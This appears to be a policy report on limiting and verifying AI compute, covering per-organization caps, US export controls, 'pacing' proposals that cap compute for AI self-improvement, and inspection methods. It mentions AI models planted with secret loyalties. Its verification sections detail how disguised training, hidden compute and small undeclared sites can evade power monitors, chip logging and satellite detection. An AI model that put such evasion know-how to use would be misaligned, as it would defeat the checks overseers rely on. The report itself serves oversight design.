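Compute matters most for exclusive access. Planting secret loyalties in a model takes very little of it. A few engineers could do so, and an army could then run the model on its own chips, with neither the developer nor the army near a cap. *AI-Enabled Coups* mostly recommends rules on what AI systems may help people do, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent parties. The paper is good support for the claim that AI could replace human cooperation, but much weaker support for a limit on chips.

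More compute gets more work done, but how much more depends on the work. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, extra copies of an AI can't make the project more than ten times faster. Research is often limited in this way, because one experiment must finish before anyone can design the next. Surveillance can be done almost entirely in parallel. The United States has about 340 million people, so each of ten million copies would need to follow the messages of only 34. Many other things a would-be dictator wants done, such as censorship, fraud and personalized propaganda, also divide easily into separate pieces.

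One objection to the whole argument is that power also depends on having a good model, and the organization with the most chips may not have the best one. Google owned more AI compute than anyone else, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged its lab to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software largely on its own. xAI chose to rent a whole data center to a competitor instead of using it. However, an organization with enough chips can close much of the gap by downloading a strong open model. A cloud company also has its customers' models on its own machines, though using one without permission would be theft.

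Data, energy and law also constrain an organization. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and a utility or a government could have switched them off. A court can freeze a company's accounts. These are serious obstacles for a company that acts alone, but smaller ones for a government, which commands the police and can give orders to the utility. The law also works only while people enforce it, and AI might make their cooperation unnecessary.

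Rivals can respond as well. The largest of the five laboratories in the table had less than three times the compute of the smallest, so it was far from too strong to oppose. This balance could change, because it depends on growth rates that no law controls. In an illustrative calculation that it calls naive, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. They would have 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five, though they could run short of money or chips long before then.

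The argument that a big enough lead in compute would be dangerous is fairly convincing, but it doesn't include a figure for how big, and nobody seems to have one. Because the danger comes from the lead, the argument supports capping an organization's share of total compute better than capping its number of chips.

### The nearest laws

American export controls are the laws that come closest to a per-entity cap, and their purpose is to keep compute from China. The Biden administration published the most ambitious of them, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in January 2025. It took effect on January 13, and companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

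The framework would have required licenses for exports of advanced chips worldwide. It set no limit on quantity for the United States and 18 close allies, and gave most other countries an allocation of 790 million points of total processing performance each through 2027. At 15,824 points per chip, this is about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count toward the allocation. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, objected to a "country-by-country quota system" that covered ordinary products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster (SIA (2025)).

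A country's allocation limited what all of its buyers could import together, and a single company could have used the whole of it. The framework's rules for trusted companies came nearer to a per-entity cap. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for a status that let it build data centers across most of the world under fixed location ratios:

- It could put no more than 25 percent of its AI compute outside the United States and the 18 allies.
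- It could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group.
- If it was American, it had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States.

An American company with one million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in India, for example, and 250,000 in all such countries together. Nothing limited the company's total, and buying another million for its data centers at home would have doubled its allowance for India.

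Companies from other countries, apart from China and other adversaries, could apply for a second status, specific to one country. It capped what a company could hold in that country at about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. This is probably the closest the United States has come to a per-entity cap, although a company could have applied for the same status in other countries.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the framework had never been enforced.

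Share limits survive on a small scale in the licensing terms for chip exports to China that the Federal Register (2026) published in January. The terms limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. A manufacturer that ships a million units of a chip to US customers may therefore send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. This limit covers each manufacturer's total shipments there and does not cap how many chips any one Chinese company may acquire.

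The November 2026 rule covers remote use of chips, which earlier controls had left out. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent the same chip in another country.

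Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" compute, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive, and data centers that already served them have 90 days to get a license. Commercial recommender systems are exempt. The rule also uses parentage to exempt some buyers. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license unless the recipient's ultimate parent is American and the exporter reports the sale.

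"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is about 758 H100s, which at 40 percent utilization could do almost 10^25 FLOP in a year, three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Officials judge applications case by case, so exceeding the threshold requires a license but is not prohibited outright.

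The count applies to each data center, or to a group of "linked data centers" that share resources and balance their work as a unified whole, so it does not cover everything a customer rents. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers, 7,000 in total, without anyone needing a license under this rule. If it then trained one model across all ten with a low-communication method, regulators would have to decide whether the training had linked the data centers.

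A per-entity cap could use much of this rule, including the ultimate-parent test, the attention to indirect access, and the requirement that data centers know who their customers are. It would also need a total for each customer, so cloud companies would have to report their figures to someone who could add them up.

### Regulating the company without limiting it

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the best-developed case for regulating each AI company as a whole. Its sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI, though the threshold could instead be based on compute spending alone. A company above the threshold would be regulated but could keep growing.

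Someone who wanted a cap could still use several of their arguments. They ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They describe a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the developer's other systems, strategies and staff. They also imagine a company with two models, a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that does, which are riskier together than apart. In all of these cases, the risk can't be judged from the features of any one model, and the organization is the better thing to regulate.

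Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company-based threshold to need less updating than a model-based one, since the leading companies change more slowly than their products. This is plausible for a threshold that triggers regulation. At 2025 prices, $1 billion bought about 32,000 H100s, and a threshold at that level will probably separate the leading laboratories from small startups for some years. The argument doesn't apply to an absolute cap, which also has to fit how much compute a company holds. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

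Hardly anyone has proposed a true per-entity cap. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight detailed proposals for international agreements into categories ranging from kill switches in chips to interviews with researchers, but none of the categories is a limit on the compute one organization may hold. This is partly because all eight proposals aim to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, so their drafters had little reason to care who owned the chips as long as inspectors could monitor them. People who worry mainly about concentrated power have tended to propose audits, shared access and antitrust enforcement instead.

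Two of the eight proposals include a cap on chip production. This would limit everyone's combined compute, but it would make it harder for smaller companies to catch up, because they could grow only by buying or renting chips from those who already had them. If production had stopped at the end of 2025, Google would have kept its quarter of the world's supply.

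## A cap on how an organization divides its compute

An allocation cap lets an organization own or rent as many chips as it likes, but limits the share it may use to build more capable AI. It must use the rest for other work, such as answering customers' queries or doing safety research. Supporters mainly want to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

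This cap became the most widely discussed limit on a whole company in the second half of 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI development, and policy writers then had to work out what pacing would involve. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that Meta might move compute from research to inference. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies could game them fairly easily.

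### Disclosure first, then a cap

The most detailed plan is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Dean and Larsen (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They want companies to publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, called verified compute allocation disclosures, and then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable.

Each company would keep a database of every chip-hour it uses. Each entry would record the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. For a research job, it would also record the code, the datasets, the AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it led to. For inference, it would record the model and the tokens, plus the transcript unless the company has promised not to keep it. An auditor could then trace a coding agent's session to the experiments it launched.

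AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs. "Capabilities" compute means any compute that helps make AI more capable, even if the same work also makes it safer. It covers training, experiments on algorithms and data, preparing training data, and inference that supports any of these. The company would convert the compute of its various chips to a common unit and estimate how much sat idle.

The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If the company had mislabeled a tenth of that compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project 96 percent of the time. If it had mislabeled only 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognize the mislabeled project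 as capabilities research from the company's own description.

An outside auditor would verify each disclosure. Dean and Larsen propose first including the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later moving them to documents with real penalties for misreporting, such as financial statements.

The table shows their example company before and after it reallocates compute.

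| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer queries that feed back into training count as capabilities work, so capabilities work falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. The proposed cap is lower, at 15 percent.

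Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure would withstand a company determined to get around it. They worry most about work done on outside compute and capabilities research done under another label, and point out that neither requires anyone to lie outright. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure. If that means 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. If it means 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share would be under 16 percent.

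### Where a one-year delay could come from

In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by one year the "intelligence explosion", a period of runaway progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up something more durable, such as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

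A cut from 66 percent to 15 reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. Progress might slow by less than that, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

**labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

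If labor stayed the same, the cut would slow software progress by a factor of 4.4^0.45, or about two. But much of the labor is now AI, which runs on the same capped chips. If labor shrank as much as compute did, progress would slow by a factor of 4.4. With the company's total compute held fixed, the cut would delay the explosion by a year if it were otherwise between three and a half months and about a year away, depending on how much labor shrank.

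The cap looks less severe when growth in chips is taken into account. Under Epoch AI's forecast, OpenAI would have about seven million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The cap would let it use 15 percent of them, or 1.05 million, for research, slightly more than the 850,000 or so it had for all its research and development a year earlier. OpenAI would also keep the models and methods of 2026.

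How well any such cap works depends on how heavily research relies on compute. METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that accounting for this expansion reduces AI's share to less than half. His argument supports rules that restrict research compute, although it relies partly on Anthropic's incentives.

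An allocation cap also covers experiments, which a per-run cap does not. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns that delaying only training runs would build up a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that companies haven't yet used. Progress could then jump when regulators allowed the next run, and in the meantime other countries could steal the methods.

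### Minimum shares for customers and published safety work

Three months earlier, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed requiring a company to devote at least 70 percent of its compute to inference for outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety work that it publishes. These minimums leave at most 5 percent for private research, a third of what Dean and Larsen would allow. They would have to apply only to chips in use, because Dean and Larsen's example company already has 7 percent of its chips idle.

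The company would publish all the code and outputs from that quarter of its compute, with limited exceptions, so its competitors would also get any advance in capabilities. This cleverly spares auditors from having to decide whether a safety project also makes AI more capable. It works best on a company that is ahead and has secrets to protect. A company that already releases its models openly would lose less by publishing, and might be glad to do capabilities research in public.

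Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure the models' capabilities and adjust the minimums in response. If officials needed an immediate stop, they could set the minimum for outside customers at 100 percent, which would halt all training. Lifland and colleagues offer these ideas tentatively, after less than a week's work.

### The California bill

On December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a sponsor. Becker's official announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, describes only its general aims of transparency, accountability and safeguards against rapidly escalating capabilities. The local news site's article *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) has more detail:

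- The bill would apply to the five laboratories "moving fastest". Becker did not specify which these are.
- Each would publish a monthly report on how much compute goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify it.
- Each would face a cap on the share of compute it devotes to recursive self-improvement.
- Each would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.
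- The California Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

Focal News gives no percentage for the cap and no length for the wait. According to the site's second article, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (Focal News, 2026), the agency could intervene only after a finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could then limit research and development, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, require that a share of compute go toward reducing risks, or delay the internal use of new models.

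Under the first description, every covered company would have a cap from the start. Under the second, the bill would require reports from all of them but impose limits only after a finding, so until then it would work as a reporting trigger. Either version would go well beyond SB 53. The bill still has to pass the legislature, as do the others in its package, which includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

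*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, so the center could presumably impose an allocation cap. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

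### Waiting before a new model builds the next

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), would limit time instead of compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes legislation with five elements, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, writes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

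During the wait, the company could use all of its chips for research as long as an older model did the work. How much the wait restricts the company therefore depends on how often it finishes a new model. If it finishes one every four months, a 14-day wait takes up 12 percent of that cycle and a 90-day wait takes up 75 percent. If AI research shortened the cycle to one month, a 90-day wait would leave the research to models three generations old. A waiting period becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, whereas a cap set at a fixed percentage of compute becomes less restrictive as a company buys more chips.

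Lifland and Dean, writing on LessWrong as elifland and romeo (2026), reach a similar conclusion in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They rate a compute cap as about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. Politics aside, they favor using both, because a cap brings an immediate slowdown and a waiting period brings long-term benefits. The waiting period could be longer than Amodei's. One option that Lifland and colleagues set out in August would restrict AI research to models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

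A waiting period would need much of the same auditing. Lifland points out that inspectors would have to make sure no hidden chips were running the new model. They would also have to check that the company wasn't doing its research with the version it sold to customers or with a competitor's newer model.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects an international agreement to be necessary.

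### What happens when the company buys more chips

The table shows a company with one million H100-equivalents that uses 66 percent of them for capabilities research, then comes under a 15 percent cap and keeps growing. The speed and 40 percent utilization are the same as before.

| | Before the cap | Cap begins | Chips double | Chips double again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total chips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
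| Chips for capabilities research | 660,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Chips for everything else | 340,000 | 850,000 | 1,700,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Research FLOP in a year | 8.3 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 7.6 × 10^27 |

When the company doubles its chips, its permitted research compute also doubles, with no change in the law. If its stock of chips grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI expected of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, its research compute returns to its pre-cap level in about 13 months. An uncapped company would by then have over four times as much. The cap therefore delays the growth of research compute by about a year but doesn't slow the growth rate after that.

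*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how compute affects the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time they take skilled people. In the model, this length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of task length. Capping research at a fixed percentage of an organization's compute would change the amount of research compute once but not its growth rate, so the model implies that progress would eventually return to its old pace. The model assumes that software cannot improve itself without more compute. That assumption is contested, and supporters of the cap worry that it is wrong.

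A regulator who wanted to hold research compute constant would have to keep lowering the percentage. With fourfold annual growth, quarterly adjustments would take the cap from 15 percent to 10.6, 7.5, 5.3 and 3.75 by the end of the year. The California agency could in principle make these cuts, but it would have to defend a new one every three months. A fixed limit on the number of research chips would be simpler. It would need the same records and sorting, and the company could still buy as many chips as it liked for its customers.

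A percentage cap also favors companies with large businesses outside AI research. On the figures for the end of 2025, a 15 percent cap would allow Anthropic 180,000 research chips and Google 750,000, if Google could count every chip it owns, including those that select advertisements or serve cloud tenants. The rule therefore has to specify which compute counts toward the total, and whether idle chips are included. If they are, a company could buy old chips, leave them switched off and still be allowed 15 more research chips for every 100 H100-equivalents it added.

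The cap also doesn't limit the size of a single model. With 150,000 chips, the company could use its whole allowance on one run and reach 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, nearly twice the highest proposed per-run ceiling. Such a run is unlikely at first because the company would have to give up its experiments, but after two doublings the run would need only a quarter of the company's research chips.

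### What counts as capabilities research

The company has an obvious reason to call its research something else, and some work does have two purposes. A classifier that recognizes dangerous answers may also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A study of why a model misbehaves can reveal a flaw in its training and make the next run more productive. Engineers may build a coding tool for customers and then use it themselves.

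Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts can apply consistently, that slows AI progress when a rule restricts the activities it covers, and that still works when companies relabel their projects. They note that counting everything an AI company does would meet all three criteria, but they would exclude some activities so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and so that outsiders get access to the models. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also ignore activities that need little compute, which is reasonable as long as researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work.

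Their preference for overcounting makes the cap harder to evade, but it would also hurt safety research. A safety project that counts because it might also improve a model competes for the same 15 percent as projects designed to improve models, and a company under commercial pressure will probably cut the safety project first. The August proposal has an advantage here because its separate minimum for safety research would protect that work.

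Undercounting capabilities research could undo much of the cap. After reallocation, Dean and Larsen's example company spends 11 percent of its compute on research outside the capabilities category. If half of that were capabilities research labeled as something else, a company that reported 15 percent would be spending 20.5 percent, over a third more. Dean and Larsen accept that they have no precise definition, but they think the exact boundary matters little provided that a company cannot use the excluded compute for large gains in capability. This seems right, but it leaves most of the difficulty to the auditors, who would have to know which unfinished research was about to produce a large gain.

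Research can also be done outside the company. A laboratory could pay a startup to run experiments on the startup's own chips and then buy the results. It could also let customers use its models to do AI research. The laboratory would record that compute as customer service, although the result could be the same as if its own staff had done the work. The rule would have to count research that the company commissions, wherever it takes place. Research that customers do for their own purposes is harder to limit, because the laboratory would have to read what they are working on to stop it.

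### Do more customers make the company more powerful?

In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute used for customers rises from 21 to 52 percent. On the earlier assumption of ten copies of a model per chip, a company with a million chips would go from running about two million copies for customers to about five million. If it then doubled its chips, it would run about ten million.

This arguably reduces its power, because customers decide what the copies do. Westover and Sheffield value outside access because it spreads power and information about what the models can do. A company that sells its best model to everyone also has less of the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al.) warns about. The research cap also makes it harder for a company to race ahead with models that nobody else can use.

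On the other hand, a company that sells more inference earns more revenue and can buy more chips, each of which raises its research allowance. Customers who replace employees with the company's models come to depend on it, and the company can raise prices or cut them off. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute lets a country run more AI workers across its economy and, if needed, its military, and counts this as an American advantage over China. If one company runs most of those workers, it also has an advantage over other American institutions, especially if the military is a customer.

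A research cap probably narrows the company's technical lead but makes the company more important to the economy. Which effect matters more depends on whether customers can switch to a rival. If there are several comparable suppliers, serving more customers gives a company little power over any of them. If there is only one supplier, the cap could strengthen its monopoly by pushing most of its chips into the business that others depend on.

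A cap on research alone also leaves the company free to use the other 85 percent for its own trading or lobbying. The August proposal is stricter, because 70 percent has to serve outsiders and the company has to publish what it does with another 25 percent. The proposal would need a strict definition of an outside customer, since a company could otherwise sell the compute to a subsidiary. Even then, a company that decided to break the law could take its customers' chips back within hours.

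## What inspectors must measure under each cap

Under a per-run cap, inspectors must know what chips are calculating and add up that computation over weeks or months. Under a per-facility cap, they must find the sites and count the chips. Under a per-organization cap, they must know who owns or rents each chip, wherever it is. Inspectors can mostly ignore what a company's work is for under these three caps, but auditors of an allocation cap have to judge it.

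### Checking a run

The same chips in the same building can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, so inspectors need evidence from the calculation itself. Much of the later work builds on a scheme by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model that the chip is holding. It records a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce.
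2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the transcript of the run it came from.
5. Inspectors re-run a few short stretches of the transcript, from one saved copy to the next, and check that they get nearly the same parameters. Small variations in the hardware rule out an exact match.

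Inspectors who accept a transcript can work out the run's total FLOP from it. Since no developer would want to hand over its data and model, the re-running to check the transcript would take place on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Only the verdict would leave the cluster.

Sampling works because a large run needs many chips. For a 90 percent chance of catching a run, Shavit's formula comes to roughly:

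**chips to inspect ≈ 2.3 ÷ (share of all chips in the run × chance that a chip has logged it)**

Suppose the world has 20 million H100s and inspectors want to catch a 30-day run. At full speed, 386 chips, or 0.0019 percent of the total, could do 10^24 FLOP in that time. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of logging at least one during the run. Inspectors would have to examine about 125,000 chips a month, or 1.5 million a year. To catch a run of 10^27 FLOP, they would have to examine only about 1,500 a year.

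Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, the 10^24 ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues would take about 1,500 inspectors, and the 10^27 ceiling would take two. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Both staffing estimates assume that every chip has the logging software, and they apply only to runs that continue to about twice the cap, because a snapshot from before the cap can't show that a run exceeded it.

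Re-running is the weaker part of the scheme. Researchers have found ways to fake the transcripts used in an earlier version, and Shavit left a secure method as an open problem. A developer could also report one long run as several short ones. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random parameters that inspectors can reproduce. Developers could then resume training an old model only if they attached its old transcript to the new one.

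### Built-in features, network taps and power meters

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the ways to check a run and found that most of the technology was unfinished. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with some of the necessary security features. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, and Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. Baker and colleagues think on-chip checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a government. Lone researchers on small budgets have broken security features from leading companies. Replacing just 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion.

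Inspectors could instead attach their own devices to the machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recorder for all the traffic that enters or leaves a data center, so that inspectors could later replay the inputs and compare the outputs. The paper offers only a schematic design and assumes that someone else keeps secret transmitters out of the building. Recording the traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers would have to redesign the networking hardware.

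Power measurement made the most visible progress in 2026. Each update to a model's parameters during training leaves a recognizable trace in the current a chip draws. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

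They then disguised the training in four ways. The original classifier, which was trained without disguised recordings, caught only 30 to 74 percent of recordings with the disguise that was hardest to detect. They retrained it on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out, each in turn. It caught at least 99 percent of recordings for three of the four disguises and 48 to 88 percent for the hardest. Adding a rule aimed at the parameter adjustment raised the rate for the hardest to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

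*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a cheaper method, which reads the counters already built into Nvidia chips once a second without slowing the chips. It was about 98 percent accurate overall but only 43 percent accurate against the disguise that was hardest to detect. A dishonest operator could also fake the readings, because they pass through the operator's own software.

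Both methods need examples of forbidden training to learn from. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids this by recording the operator's declared work and flagging anything different. On one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. The method also depends on an honest recording. If the operator trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

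One power meter for a whole site would be far simpler to install. The chips in a large training run pause together about once a second to exchange data, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*) detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise they tried escaped detection over a full day in 13 percent of runs, and in small tests it required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result. However, nobody has yet tried the method on a real data center, and other work with a regular rhythm would also trigger it.

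### How much computation could remain hidden

For a per-run cap, inspectors need to know how much training took place, not only whether any did. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which the operator logs what every chip did, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

Power readings alone are a poor basis for estimating how much computation was done. The energy used by each operation depends on the number format, the values being processed and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the effect on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, inspectors using only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number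 format than the declared work. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the amount they could not rule out fell to 5.9 percent.

If that margin held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP a year. That would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 20 days, but reaching a cap of 10^27 would take 54 years. The same instruments could therefore be adequate for the higher cap but far too coarse for the lower one.

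Until better technology is ready, inspectors would have to rely on being physically present. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods need years of development, but that physical access can often replace them. The draft treaty starts by giving inspectors continuous access to the chips. If they can't verify what some chips are doing, the operator has to switch those chips off, and the inspectors check that they stay off. This is reliable and needs no new technology, but the owner loses all the legitimate work the chips could have done.

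### Finding and counting sites

Once inspectors know where a data center is, they can count its chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this immediately. These measures don't help with undeclared sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a site can be before it becomes indistinguishable from ordinary buildings. They used published data on cooling, power and construction to compare sites of four sizes, from 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, even though the chips fit in a building of 2,000 square meters. Such cooling is unusual for a building that small. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

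Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

The satellite evidence comes from a single classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the classifier identified. They acknowledge that they rely on one analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better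 methods.

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide and stress that the range is uncertain. At 40 percent utilization, a site with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one with 100,000 would need less than ten months. Either could reach 10^24 FLOP within days. The minimum time to violation is therefore long enough to be useful only if inspectors can find the larger sites or governments choose the higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP.

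Utility records would help only a little. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, as well as factories and cryptocurrency mines with equally steady demand. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation to see the records, whereas they can use satellite images without anyone's permission.

A facility cap of 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, is near the smallest size that satellite images can detect, so most sites that broke it openly would be visible. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s is about 600 times lower. Satellite images can't help enforce a limit that low, and governments would have to track the chips.

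Satellites also show buildings and cooling equipment, from which inspectors can estimate a site's power better than its computing speed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* combines images with regulatory filings and information about available chips to estimate that one site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its machines. It projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by late 2028. At that efficiency, a site just under 10 megawatts could hold almost 23,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors would see fewer of the sites that matter.

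### Tracing owners and tenants

Chip owners are easier to identify than chip locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company, but had identified sites for only 15 percent of them. The site search covered only large facilities, so a more thorough one would narrow the gap. Of the 4.5 million chips with no identified owner, about 1.1 million were counted in the Chinese total, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown buyers.

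Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The one-million cap considered earlier would allow one organization to hold the same number.

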